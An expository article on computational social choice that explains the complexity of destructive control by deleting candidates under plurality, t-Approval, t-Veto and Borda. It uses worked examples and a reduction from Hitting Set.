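# The NP-hardness of destructive control by deleting candidates under t-Approval, t-Veto and Borda

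## The problem of stopping a candidate by removing others

In destructive control by deleting candidates, the person or body in charge of an election (the "chair") tries to make one particular candidate lose by taking other candidates off the ballot. The votes stay the same. Researchers in computational social choice, which studies voting with the tools of computer science, want to know how hard it is for the chair to work out which candidates to remove. The difficulty depends on the voting rule and the number of voters, and even more on whether each removal takes away a single candidate or a whole group.

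Removing a losing candidate can change who wins, even if no voter changes her preferences. In an election with seven voters, suppose three rank candidate d first, p second and a third, two rank p first, then d, then a, and two rank a first, then p, then d. Under plurality, each voter gives one point to her favourite, so d wins with 3 points, against 2 each for p and a. If the chair removes a, the two voters who ranked a first give their points to p, and p beats d by 4 to 3. The choice of whom to remove also matters, because if the chair removes p instead, the two voters who ranked p first give their points to d, and d beats a by 5 to 2.

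The same ballots produce a different winner, p, under two other common rules, Borda and Veto. Under Borda, each voter gives a candidate as many points as there are candidates she ranks below him, so here she gives 2, 1 and 0 points. Three voters give d 2 points and two give him 1, for a total of 8. Candidate p gets 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 points, and a gets 4. Under Veto, each voter vetoes the candidate she ranks last, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Five voters veto a, two veto d and nobody vetoes p.

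| | d | p | a | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, points | 3 | 2 | 2 | d |
| Plurality after the deletion of a, points | 3 | 4 | – | p |
| Borda, points | 8 | 9 | 4 | p |
| Veto, vetoes (fewest wins) | 2 | 0 | 5 | p |

A chair who wants to stop d therefore needs to delete candidates only under plurality, because d does not win under Borda or Veto with these votes.

### Elections and voting rules

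An election consists of a set C of candidates and a list V of voters. Each voter has a preference order, a ranking of all the candidates from the one she likes most to the one she likes least, without ties. When the chair deletes candidates, each voter keeps her order over those who remain. A voting rule takes the orders and returns the set of winners, which can hold more than one candidate if there is a tie at the top. The rules that matter here all work by counting points or vetoes:

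- t-Approval: each voter gives one point to each of the t candidates she ranks highest. Plurality is the case t = 1.
- t-Veto: each voter vetoes the t candidates she ranks lowest, and the fewest vetoes win. Veto is the case t = 1.
- Borda: each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate she ranks below him.

With m candidates, t-Veto has the same winners as (m − t)-Approval, because a voter who vetoes t candidates in effect approves the rest. In the seven-voter election, Veto is equivalent to 2-Approval, which gives 5 points to d, 7 to p and 2 to a. This equivalence holds only while m is fixed. Deleting candidates lowers m without changing t, so the two families need separate treatment.

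The Borda score of d is also the sum, over every other candidate c, of the number of voters who prefer d to c, and this form is often easier to use. Three of the seven voters prefer d to p and five prefer d to a, so the score is again 8.

### Where the question came from

In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it is to control an election. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) credits them with opening the subject. In their model, the election's chair wants a given candidate to win and can add or delete candidates, add or delete voters, or split the candidates or the voters into groups for a preliminary round. They analyzed seven such moves for plurality and for Condorcet voting, where a candidate wins only by beating every other candidate in a head-to-head majority contest.

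Thirteen years later, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005; journal version 2007) introduced the problem of stopping a candidate in *Anyone but Him*. They kept the same seven moves but gave the chair the opposite aim, to prevent a detested candidate from winning. Researchers now call this "destructive" control, and they call control that aims to make a candidate win "constructive".

Hemaspaandra and colleagues consider the objection that a rational chair would rather choose the winner than merely exclude a loser. They reply that exclusion may be possible when choosing the winner is not. Condorcet voting is an example. Deciding whether a chair can make a candidate win by adding a limited number of voters is NP-hard, so most researchers expect that no efficient general method exists, whereas deciding whether the chair can block a candidate in the same way is easy.

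Under some voting rules, deleting other candidates cannot stop a winner from winning. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head to head, and so still beats those who remain after a deletion. In approval voting, each voter says yes or no to every candidate separately, so a deletion doesn't change the remaining candidates' scores, and the winner still wins. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call such rules immune. Despite its similar name, t-Approval is not immune, because each voter always gives out exactly t points. If one of the t recipients is deleted, that point goes to the next candidate in the voter's ranking. The seven-voter election shows this lack of immunity for plurality, the simplest case.

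### The chair's question, stated exactly

Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Elections with Few Voters*, the main source on elections of this kind with very few voters, put the question as follows, apart from notation:

- Given: an election (C, V), a despised candidate d in C, and a budget k, which is the largest number of deletions the chair may make.
- Question: is there a set of at most k candidates, not including d, whose deletion leaves d outside the set of winners?

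This is a decision problem, meaning that the answer for every input is yes or no. For the seven voters under plurality, the answer is no with k = 0 and yes with k = 1. Under Borda and Veto, the answer is already yes with k = 0.

The chair is not allowed to delete d because that single deletion would always succeed. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that, without this ban, every rule whose winners can be found efficiently would be trivially open to attack. The ban also fits the situations people have in mind, where the chair has some discretion over marginal candidates but could hardly remove the front-runner without a scandal.

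A larger budget never hurts the chair, since he need not use all of it, but deleting more candidates can. In the example, deleting both a and p leaves d as the only candidate, so d wins. To succeed, the chair must leave at least one candidate, the rival p, who ends with a better score than d. The rival need not win the election, because a third candidate may do better still and the chair only wants d to lose. An algorithm can therefore take each candidate other than d in turn as p and check whether deleting at most k candidates can put p ahead of d. With m candidates, this gives m − 1 subproblems, and the chair can succeed if any of them has a solution.

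The chair in this problem knows every vote. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this strong assumption with the example of a computer science department in which, after long discussions, most people know where everyone stands. They also argue that full knowledge is a special case of any reasonable model of partial knowledge, so a proof that the problem is hard for a chair who knows every vote carries over to a chair who knows less. The argument does not extend to efficient algorithms, because an algorithm that needs all the votes as input is of little use to a chair who has only some of them.

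### Not winning, and not winning alone

Definitions of the problem differ in how they treat ties. Chen and colleagues use the nonunique-winner model, in which the chair succeeds only if d is not among the winners, so a shared first place for d counts as a failure. Hemaspaandra and colleagues followed Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in using the unique-winner model, in which the chair succeeds if d is not the sole winner, so a tie for first place is enough. Hemaspaandra and the same colleagues later switched to the nonunique-winner model in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008), written with Piotr Faliszewski.

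The two definitions give different answers if one of the two voters who rank a first is removed. Six voters remain, and under plurality d leads with 3 points to 2 for p and 1 for a. If the chair deletes a, then d and p tie at 3, so the chair succeeds in the unique-winner model but not in the other. No other deletion helps, since d beats a by 5 to 1 without p and wins unopposed without both.

Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* that the two versions of the deletion problem have the same yes-instances under a voting rule exactly when that rule never produces more than one winner. One direction of the proof is short. If a rule allows ties, there is an election in which d ties for first place. With k = 0, the answer for this election is yes in the unique-winner model, because d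 is not the sole winner, and no in the nonunique-winner model, because d is still a winner. All the rules above allow ties, so the two versions differ for each of them.

The unique-winner and nonunique-winner versions of a control problem are different problems, but in practice they are usually equally hard. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the known results for two more complex rules, and all but one hold in both models. The exception is destructive control by deleting candidates under the Schulze method, which is based on pairwise comparisons. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for the nonunique-winner model but leaves the unique-winner case open. It is therefore safest to read each theorem as applying only to the model in which it was proved. The results by Chen and colleagues on elections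 with few voters all use the nonunique-winner model, which is stricter because d may not even tie for first place.

### What it means for the problem to be hard

The chair can always answer the question by trying every set of at most k deletions and recounting the votes, but there may be too many sets to try. With 200 candidates and a budget of 20, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁷ ways to choose exactly 20 candidates other than d. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 40 billion years.

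Complexity theory classifies problems by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Counting the votes under plurality, Veto or Borda is in P. By convention, "efficient" and "tractable" mean polynomial time, even though an algorithm whose running time grows as the fiftieth power of the input length would be useless in practice.

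The class NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. The chair's problem belongs to NP because, given a list of at most k candidates, he can delete them, recount and see whether d has lost. This relies on the recount being easy, and for some rules it is not. Hemaspaandra and colleagues mention that under the election system Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876, even determining whether a given candidate has won seems to lie beyond NP.

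Other problems in NP look quite unlike elections. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. No known algorithm does this significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems, including colouring maps with three colours and planning shortest round trips, are equivalent to it in that an efficient algorithm for any one would yield efficient algorithms for all.

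Reductions connect these problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a translation, computable in polynomial time, that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a function f such that x is a yes-instance of A if and only if f(x) is a yes-instance of B. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B can also solve A fast by translating first, so B is at least as hard as A.

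A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because reductions can be chained, a problem can be proved NP-hard by reducing a single known NP-hard problem to it. For the chair's problem, one takes a problem such as Set Cover (can at most k of the given sets together contain every element?) and turns each of its instances into an election in which the chair can stop d exactly when such a cover exists. Proving this equivalence takes two arguments. Every cover must give a successful deletion, and every successful deletion, including those the designer of the election did not intend, must give a cover. Most of the work in such proofs goes into the second argument.

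NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Hardness theorems about elections therefore carry the condition "unless P = NP", stated or implied. On 24 November 2026, just after an AI-written proof had settled an algebraic counterpart of the question, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that P versus NP itself was still far out of reach for both people and machines. Most theorists, including Fortnow, believe that the classes differ.

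"NP-hard" also does not mean "needs exponential time". The exponential-time hypothesis made that stronger claim about 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true. It held that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. For every such c, the new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes fewer steps than that once n is large enough. Its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so 3-SAT remains NP-complete and the P versus NP question remains open.

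An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances, such as the seven-voter election, which anyone can solve by hand. The theorem shows only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance correctly, unless P = NP.

### Few voters and many candidates

If an election has only a handful of candidates, the chair can try every possible deletion, so the interesting cases have many candidates. Chen and colleagues point out that many of these elections have very few voters, and they give three examples. A university hiring committee has a few members and perhaps hundreds of applications. A group of friends planning a holiday seldom has more than a dozen members, but they choose among everything that travel agents, hotels and airlines offer. A meta-search engine sends a query to several search engines, treats each as a voter that ranks web pages, and merges the rankings into one.

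In all of these examples, somebody removes candidates before the vote. The committee drops applicants with too few publications, the friends drop destinations that cost too much, and the search engines leave out pages that look irrelevant. Since this step is normal and even necessary, a chair can abuse it without drawing much attention. Members of a small group may also know each other well enough to predict each other's votes, which Chen and colleagues find especially plausible for the hiring committee. This makes the assumption that the chair knows all the votes much easier to accept here than in a national election. For the meta-search engine, the assumption is almost literally true, because whoever runs it receives all the rankings before merging them. The model leaves out how others might react. A colleague who notices that a strong applicant is missing may ask for him back or remove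 another applicant in return, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that control problems do not capture this full game.

If there are few voters, it makes sense to measure running time in terms of the number of voters, n, and the input length, L, separately. Parameterized complexity is the branch of complexity theory that does this, and three of its notions matter here.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(n) times a fixed power of L. The function f may grow very fast, but the number of voters affects only this factor. A problem is in the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in time L to the power f(n). This is still polynomial for any fixed number of voters, but the exponent rises with n. With m = 200 candidates and n = 10 voters, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ · m² steps finishes in about 41 million steps, well under a second on an ordinary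 computer, while one that takes mⁿ steps takes about 10²³. FPT algorithms can still be slow. Bui and colleagues remark that a factor of 2 to the power of the parameter may already make an algorithm impractical when the parameter is 100.

The worst of the three cases is para-NP-hardness, where the problem is NP-hard even if the number of voters is a small constant, say three. Such a problem cannot be in XP unless P = NP. On elections with three voters, an XP algorithm would run in time L to the power f(3), which is polynomial because f(3) is a constant, so it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The difficulty comes entirely from the candidates and the effects of deleting them, so having few voters does not help the chair.

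The problem has two versions. In single deletion, each deletion removes one candidate. In bundled deletion, each candidate has a bundle of other candidates who are removed with him, and the whole removal counts as one deletion against the budget.

Bundles arise naturally in the examples. A committee that rejects an applicant for a thin publication record may have to reject everyone whose record is thinner, and friends who rule out a hotel because of its price will probably rule out more expensive ones too. Since the chair may not delete d, the chair may not use any bundle that contains d.

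With few voters, single deletion is tractable but bundled deletion is hard. Chen and colleagues proved that single deletion is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters under every t-Approval and t-Veto rule, including plurality and Veto, and that under Borda it can be solved in polynomial time for any number of voters. They also proved that bundled deletion is NP-hard with one voter under t-Veto, with two under Borda and under t-Approval for t of at least 2, and with three under plurality.

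## How a deletion changes the scores under each rule

All of these results rest on a few facts about how the scores move when a candidate leaves the ballot. The facts hold for single and bundled deletion alike, because a candidate's score depends only on who remains, and not on how the others came to be removed. They do differ between rules. An election with four candidates and seven voters is enough to show the differences. From best to worst, the voters rank the candidates as follows:

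- three voters: d, a, b, p
- one voter: a, b, p, d
- one voter: b, p, d, a
- two voters: p, d, a, b

The chair wants p to finish ahead of d and considers deleting a, b or both. Each cell of the table gives d's result, followed by p's.

| Deleted | Plurality, points | Veto, vetoes (fewest wins) | Borda, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | 14, 9 |
| a | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 8, 6 |
| b | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 9, 7 |
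| a and b | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |

Before any deletion, d is a winner under all three rules, though under Veto he ties with a for first place. No single deletion changes that, but if both a and b are deleted, he loses under all three. Only p and d then remain, so each rule becomes a majority vote, and four of the seven voters prefer p to d. The rules differ in what each of the two deletions contributes to his defeat.

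### Points under t-Approval

Suppose the chair deletes one of the t candidates to whom a voter gives a point. The candidate in place t + 1 then moves into the top t and gains a point. If the chair instead deletes a candidate ranked lower, this voter's points don't change. Remaining candidates never lose points, so the chair cannot reduce the score of d and has to raise the score of p instead. He must also leave at least t + 1 candidates, since otherwise every voter gives everyone a point and d ties for first place.

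Under plurality, a voter who ranks a, b, p, d gives her point to a. If the chair deletes only a, the point goes to b, and if he deletes only b, it stays with a. The point goes to p only if he deletes both. More generally, under t-Approval, if a voter ranks s candidates above p and s is at least t, p gets her point only after the chair has deleted s − t + 1 of them. Chen and colleagues observe that for p to get the point under plurality, the chair has to delete everyone the voter prefers to p.

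Many hardness proofs also need a precaution, because deleting a candidate from the top t of a vote gives a point to the next candidate in line. Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, extends a construction for plurality to t-Approval by placing t − 1 dummy candidates directly behind the first candidate in each vote. The dummies take the extra points, so the vote works as it did under plurality. However, the chair could then delete a dummy to move p into the top t of a vote. Lin prevents this by adding voters who rank t of the dummies first and d immediately after them. Deleting one of these dummies then gives d a point as well, while p gains at most one, so the deletion does not help the chair.

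### Vetoes under t-Veto

Under t-Veto, when the chair deletes one of the t candidates a voter vetoes, that veto moves up to the lowest-ranked candidate she did not already veto. Deleting anyone else leaves her vetoes unchanged. A remaining candidate can therefore gain vetoes but never lose them, so the chair can stop d from winning only by giving d more vetoes. If a voter ranks s candidates below d and s is at least t, she vetoes d only after s − t + 1 of them have been deleted. Again the chair must leave at least t + 1 candidates, or every voter vetoes everyone.

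In the example, the two voters who rank p, d, a, b veto b. Deleting b moves their vetoes to a, and deleting a as well moves them to d. The voter who ranks b, p, d, a vetoes a, so deleting a alone moves her veto to d.

With four candidates, 2-Veto and 2-Approval always choose the same winners, but deleting one candidate can make the winners differ. Under 2-Approval, d starts with 5 points and p with 3, so under 2-Veto d has 2 vetoes and p has 4. If the chair deletes b, each voter under 2-Approval still approves two of the three remaining candidates, and d leads p by 6 points to 4. Under 2-Veto, each voter now vetoes two of the three, and d and p tie with 4 vetoes each.

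### The difference formula for Borda

When the chair deletes candidate c under Borda, each remaining candidate loses one point for every voter who ranked that candidate above c, and no candidate gains any. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, describe this as shortening the list of available scores from m − 1, …, 0 to m − 2, …, 0.

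Since all scores fall or stay the same, the effect of a deletion depends on which candidates lose more points. In the example, deleting a lowers d's score by six points, because six voters rank d above a, and p's by only three. The difference can be much smaller. In a ten-voter election that Chen and colleagues built for the constructive problem, where the chair wants p to win, deleting one of the key candidates lowers the scores of a few others by six points and everyone else's by five, and their whole proof depends on that one-point difference.

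To compare p and d directly, write N(x, y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y, and N(x, y, z) for the number who rank these three in that order, with or without others in between. The Borda score of p is N(p, d) plus the sum of N(p, c) over all other candidates c, and the score of d is N(d, p) plus the sum of N(d, c). Subtracting gives

score(p) − score(d) = N(p, d) − N(d, p) + Σ [N(p, c) − N(d, c)].

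Now take one candidate c and ask what each voter adds to N(p, c) − N(d, c). A voter who ranks c below both p and d appears in both terms and cancels out. One who ranks c above both appears in neither. A voter with the order p, c, d adds 1, and a voter with the order d, c, p subtracts 1. Hence

score(p) − score(d) = N(p, d) − N(d, p) + Σ [N(p, c, d) − N(d, c, p)],

where the sum runs over the remaining candidates other than p and d.

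For the seven voters, N(p, d) − N(d, p) is 4 − 3 = 1. The three voters who rank d, a, b, p place both a and b between d and p, and no voter who ranks p above d places either of them in between. So a and b each contribute −3, and p's score minus d's is 1 − 3 − 3 = −5, which agrees with their scores of 9 and 14.

By the formula, deleting a candidate c changes the score difference between p and d only in the votes that rank c between them. The deletion raises p relative to d by N(d, c, p) − N(p, c, d). This number depends only on how the voters order p, c and d, which no other deletion changes, so the effects of several deletions add up. In the example, deleting a and b, in either order, raises p relative to d by 3 each time, which changes the difference from −5 to +1.

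For single deletion, this reduces the chair's task against a fixed rival to picking the most useful candidates to delete, which is why the problem is polynomial under Borda. *Controlling Elections by Replacing Candidates or Votes* (Loreggia, Narodytska and colleagues, 2015) gives the underlying reason while discussing a related problem, in which the chair replaces candidates with new ones. Consecutive places in a Borda ballot always differ by the same number of points, so moving p and d up one place each leaves the gap between them unchanged. Under plurality only first and second place differ in this way, and under Veto only the last two places do, so the same move can change the gap.

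This additivity has two limits. The first is that it holds for individual candidates but not always for bundles, even under Borda, because bundles can overlap. If the chair deletes two bundles that both contain candidate a, the removal of a counts only once, so the effect of the second bundle depends on which candidates the first has already removed.

The formula is also limited to one pair of candidates at a time, so a deletion that helps p against d may not help p against another candidate. Zhou and colleagues use this in a hardness proof for the constructive problem. They build an election in which p starts tied with many opponents. Each opponent is ranked above p in one particular vote, with a block of other candidates between them. To put p ahead of everyone, the chair has to remove at least one candidate from every block. The blocks overlap, and finding a few deletions that include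 a candidate from every block is as hard as Dominating Set, the problem of choosing a few vertices of a graph so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour.

In *Resolute control*, Gupta, Roy and colleagues (2022) found a similar jump when the chair wants to stop a whole set of candidates from winning under Borda. They showed that, under a standard assumption of parameterized complexity, no algorithm for this problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of deletions.

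### Why the effects do not add up under t-Approval and t-Veto

Measured by how far p gains on d, the two deletions in the example have these values:

| | a deleted first | a deleted after b | b deleted first | b deleted after a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Veto | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Borda | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The final scores never depend on the order of the deletions. Under plurality and Veto, however, how much a deletion helps the chair depends on which other candidates the chair deletes. A chair who tested candidates one at a time would conclude that deleting candidate a is useless under plurality, even though the plan fails without it.

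The source of this behaviour is a threshold in each vote. Take one voter and let u be the number of remaining candidates she ranks above both p and d, and w the number she ranks between them. Under t-Approval there are three cases:

| Who gets a point from this voter | Condition |
|---|---|
| neither p nor d | u ≥ t |
| only the one she prefers | u ≤ t − 1 and u + w ≥ t − 1 |
| both p and d | u + w ≤ t − 2 |

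While u is above t, deleting one more candidate does not change the score difference between p and d. When u falls from t to t − 1, the difference changes by one point in favour of whichever of the two this voter prefers. If t is at least 2, further deletions can cancel this change by bringing the other one into the top t as well, so the chair can delete too many candidates as well as too few. In the example, deleting both a and b under 2-Approval leaves d and p with 7 points each, so d still shares first place. The same table applies to t-Veto if the vote is reversed and u counts the candidates below both. In the middle case, only the one the voter likes less then receives a veto. Chen and colleagues use these conditions as constraints in their algorithm for few voters.

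For t = 1, the third case cannot occur while both p and d remain, and the second reduces to u = 0. So under plurality, the contest between p and d depends only on candidates whom some voters rank above both. Under Veto it depends only on candidates ranked below both, and under Borda only on those ranked between them. The same two deletions therefore affect the scores through different voters. Under plurality, p gains its points from the voters who rank a, b, p, d and b, p, d, a. Under Veto, d gains its extra vetoes from the voter who ranks b, p, d, a and the two who rank p, d, a, b. Under Borda, p's entire gain on d comes from the three voters who rank d first, each of whom gives d three more points than p before the deletions and one more afterwards.

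### Why approval voting with fixed ballots is immune

In ordinary approval voting, each voter says yes or no to every candidate separately, so a deletion leaves the other scores unchanged and the rule is immune to this kind of control. Suppose each of the seven voters says yes to the two candidates she ranks highest. Then d has 5 yes votes, a has 4, p has 3 and b has 2. If the chair deletes a and b, d still has 5 and p still has 3.

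The same holds in every election, whether the chair removes candidates one at a time or in groups. Hemaspaandra and colleagues define immunity for sole winners and derive it from a version of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires the sole winner among a set of candidates to remain the sole winner in every smaller set that includes him. Approval voting meets this condition. Plurality violates it in the example, where d is the sole winner among four candidates but loses when only he and p are left.

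Immunity protects d's victory more firmly than NP-hardness could, because no amount of computing power lets the chair make d lose. It also makes the chair's decision problem trivial, since the answer is yes if d is already losing and no otherwise, which he can check by counting the ballots.

The protection depends on voters keeping the same approvals when candidates are deleted. If each of the seven voters instead replaces a deleted choice with the next remaining candidate in her ranking, she is in effect voting by 2-Approval. Deleting a and b then raises d's score from 5 to 7 and p's from 3 to 7, so d no longer leads p.

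## Deleting candidates one at a time with many voters

When each deletion removes exactly one candidate and there can be any number of voters, the chair's problem is NP-hard under plurality, t-Approval and t-Veto, but solvable in polynomial time under Borda. Single deletion is the special case of bundled deletion in which every bundle is empty, so the hardness results also hold for bundled deletion, but the Borda algorithm does not extend to it.

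Under t-Approval, most other ways of stopping a candidate from winning are computationally easy. In *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, Lin gives polynomial-time algorithms for stopping d by bribing voters, casting extra votes, or adding or deleting voters. Each algorithm takes every rival p in turn and makes the changes that help p most against d. To delete voters, for example, it removes those who give a point to d but not to p. Each removal reduces d's lead over p by one point, no matter which other voters are removed. A chair who deletes candidates can also take the rivals in turn, but how much one deletion helps p may depend on which other candidates are deleted, and the hardness proofs use this dependence.

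### The election built from Hitting Set

Suppose a club wants to send a few members to a meeting so that each of its committees has someone there. Finding the smallest such delegation is an instance of Hitting Set, one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The decision problem is as follows:

- Given: r elements x₁, x₂, …, a list of q sets S₁, S₂, … of these elements, and a number h no larger than r.
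- Question: are there at most h elements such that every set contains at least one of them?

A selection that meets every set is a hitting set. The problem is Set Cover with the roles of elements and sets exchanged.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn each instance into a plurality election. The candidates are d, p and one element candidate for each element, and the chair may delete at most k = r − h of them. The voters form four groups, and the last column of the table gives the size of each group for an example with three elements, the sets S₁ = {x₁, x₂} and S₂ = {x₂, x₃}, and h = 1.

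| Group | Number of voters | Ranking, best first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of d | 2(r − h) + 2q(h + 1) + 4 | d, p, the rest | 16 |
| Supporters of p | 2q(h + 1) + 5 | p, d, the rest | 13 |
| Set voters | 2(h + 1) for each set S | the members of S, d, the rest | 4 per set |
| Element voters | 2 for each element x | x, p, the rest | 2 per element |

The supporters give d a lead of 2(r − h) − 1 points over p. Each time the chair deletes an element candidate, two points from the element voters go to p. As long as one member of a set remains, that member gets the points of the set's voters, but if the chair deletes every member, 2(h + 1) points go to d. The chair therefore has to delete many element candidates while leaving at least one member of each set. The element candidates that remain form the hitting set.

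In the example, the only hitting set of size 1 is {x₂}, and the budget is 2.

| Element candidates who stay | Points of d | Points of p |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 16 | 13 |
| any two of them | 16 | 15 |
| x₂ | 16 | 17 |
| x₁ | 20 | 17 |
| x₃ | 20 | 17 |

The chair can stop d only by keeping x₂ and deleting the other two. If he keeps only x₁, he deletes every member of S₂, and that set's four voters then give their points to d. If he keeps both x₁ and x₃, he keeps a member of every set, but p gains only two points and remains one point behind.

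Deleting any one of the three element candidates alone gains p two points on d, but only one of the three possible pairs works. A chair who ranked candidates by their separate effects would have no reason to prefer that pair.

### Both directions of the proof

To show that the translation is correct, one has to prove that the chair can stop d exactly when a hitting set of at most h elements exists. Let y be the number of element candidates who stay, and z the number of sets that have lost all their members. As long as p remains in the election, the scores are

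score(d) = 2(r − h) + 2q(h + 1) + 4 + 2(h + 1)z,

score(p) = 2q(h + 1) + 5 + 2(r − y).

Subtracting gives

score(p) − score(d) = 1 + 2(h − y) − 2(h + 1)z.

Suppose first that there is a hitting set of at most h elements. If it has fewer than h, we can add arbitrary elements until it has exactly h, and it will still be a hitting set. The chair keeps the corresponding candidates and deletes the other r − h, which uses his whole budget. Then y = h and z = 0, so p leads d by one point.

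Now suppose the chair has stopped d from winning by deleting some candidates. Then some candidate must have more points than d, and it can only be p. While p remains, an element candidate gets at most 2(h + 1) points from the voters of each set and 2 from its own element voters. Its total is therefore at most 2q(h + 1) + 2, which is at least two fewer than d has.

Deleting p does not help an element candidate either. All 2q(h + 1) + 5 supporters of p then give their points to d, bringing d's total to at least 2(r − h) + 4q(h + 1) + 9. An element candidate gets at most 2q(h + 1) points from the set voters and 2r from the element voters. So d leads every element candidate by at least 2q(h + 1) + 9 − 2h, which is positive whenever there is at least one set.

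So p is still in the election and leads d, which makes the difference above positive. If any set had lost all its members, the difference would be at most 1 + 2h − 2(h + 1) = −1. Hence z = 0, and the remaining element candidates form a hitting set. The difference is then 1 + 2(h − y), which is positive only if y is at most h, and this completes the proof.

The argument depends on the size of the set groups. The chair needs to delete r − h element candidates, and deleting more could gain at most 2h further points for p. Emptying a single set loses him 2(h + 1) points, so it can never benefit him.

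The second half of the proof doesn't use the limit on the number of deletions, since any deletions that stop d from winning leave a hitting set of at most h elements. Destructive control under plurality therefore remains hard even when the chair may delete any number of candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues state the result for unique winners, but it holds in both winner models because p's score is always odd and d's is always even, so the two never tie.

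The election has 4r − 2h + 6q(h + 1) + 9 voters, which is 43 in the example and 3,689 for an instance with 100 elements, 50 sets and h = 10. The input lists the votes one by one, so the translation has to write out each of them. It can do this in polynomial time because the number of votes is bounded by a polynomial in r and q. But the number of voters grows with the instance, so the proof does not show hardness for elections with a fixed number of voters, such as three.

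The same votes work for several other kinds of control. If the election starts with only d and p, and the chair may add up to h element candidates, he can keep d from winning exactly when there is a hitting set of at most h elements. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also use the construction for chairs who split the candidates or the voters into groups for a preliminary round.

In March 2026 they revised the paper to correct half of the proof of Theorem 4.21, which concerns approval voting when the voters are split, so the deletion result for plurality is unaffected. The theorem states that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given candidate can be kept from winning by dividing the voters into two committees, each of which sends its winners to a final vote. When all candidates who tie for first place in a committee advance, the published algorithm sometimes reported that no division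 would work when one did. The correction gives a seven-vote example and a new algorithm that repairs the proof.

### Dummy candidates for t-Approval and t-Veto

Lin adapts this election to t-Approval by giving each vote its own t − 1 dummies, which he calls buffer candidates. For t = 2, with g as the dummy, the votes begin as follows. Under 2-Veto, one reads them from the bottom up.

| Group | 2-Approval, from the top | 2-Veto, from the bottom |
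|---|---|---|
| Supporters of d | d, g, p | p, g, d |
| Supporters of p | p, g, d | d, g, p |
| Set voters | the members of S, g, d | the members of S, g, p |
| Element voters | x, g, p | x, g, d |

Under 2-Approval, the supporters of d give their points to d and a dummy. An element voter gives hers to x and a dummy, and if the chair deletes x, the point x had goes to p. A set voter gives d no point while any member of her set remains, because that member and the dummy take her top two places. Once the chair has deleted all the members, d moves into second place and gets a point. Apart from the points that go to dummies and to further members of the sets, everything works as it does under plurality.

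With these votes alone, the chair could benefit from deleting dummies. In the 43-voter example, deleting x₁ and the dummy in one vote that begins d, g, p would give p 13 + 2 + 1 = 16 points. This would tie p with d, although two element candidates remain instead of one. In the unique-winner model, a tie is enough for the chair to succeed. The chair could therefore succeed in elections built from instances that have a hitting set of size h + 1 but none of size h, so the translation would be incorrect.

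Lin's remedy adds one voter, who ranks t dummies first and d next, for every vote that ranks p below dummies. For t = 2, this enlarges the example to 65 voters and 91 candidates, 86 of them dummies.

The limit on deletions makes the result easy to check in the nonunique-winner model. Initially p is 2(r − h) − 1 points behind d, and the chair can delete r − h candidates. For p to take the lead, each deletion must gain p two points on d on average. Deleting an element candidate gains p at most two points, and deleting a dummy at most one. So the chair must use every deletion on an element candidate without emptying any set, which leaves a hitting set of exactly h elements. No other candidate can overtake d, since element candidates and dummies have too few points.

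For t-Veto, Lin exchanges the roles of p and d. The larger group of supporters now vetoes p, and the smaller group vetoes d. Deleting an element candidate gives d two more vetoes, and emptying a set gives p 2(h + 1) more. In the example, d starts with 13 vetoes and p with 16. If the chair deletes x₁ and x₃, d has 17 and p still has 16, so p is ahead. The additional voters rank t dummies at the bottom and p just above them, so that deleting a dummy also gives p another veto.

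As printed, this version has a gap. The dummies have at most two vetoes each, far fewer than d, so d does not win even before the chair deletes anyone, and the answer to every instance is yes. The theorem still holds, because the construction can be repaired by adding, for each candidate other than p and d, voters who rank that candidate last and p and d first. If each of these groups is larger than the original electorate, all the other candidates always have more vetoes than d, and only p can beat d. The new voters veto neither p nor d, so the contest between the two stays the same.

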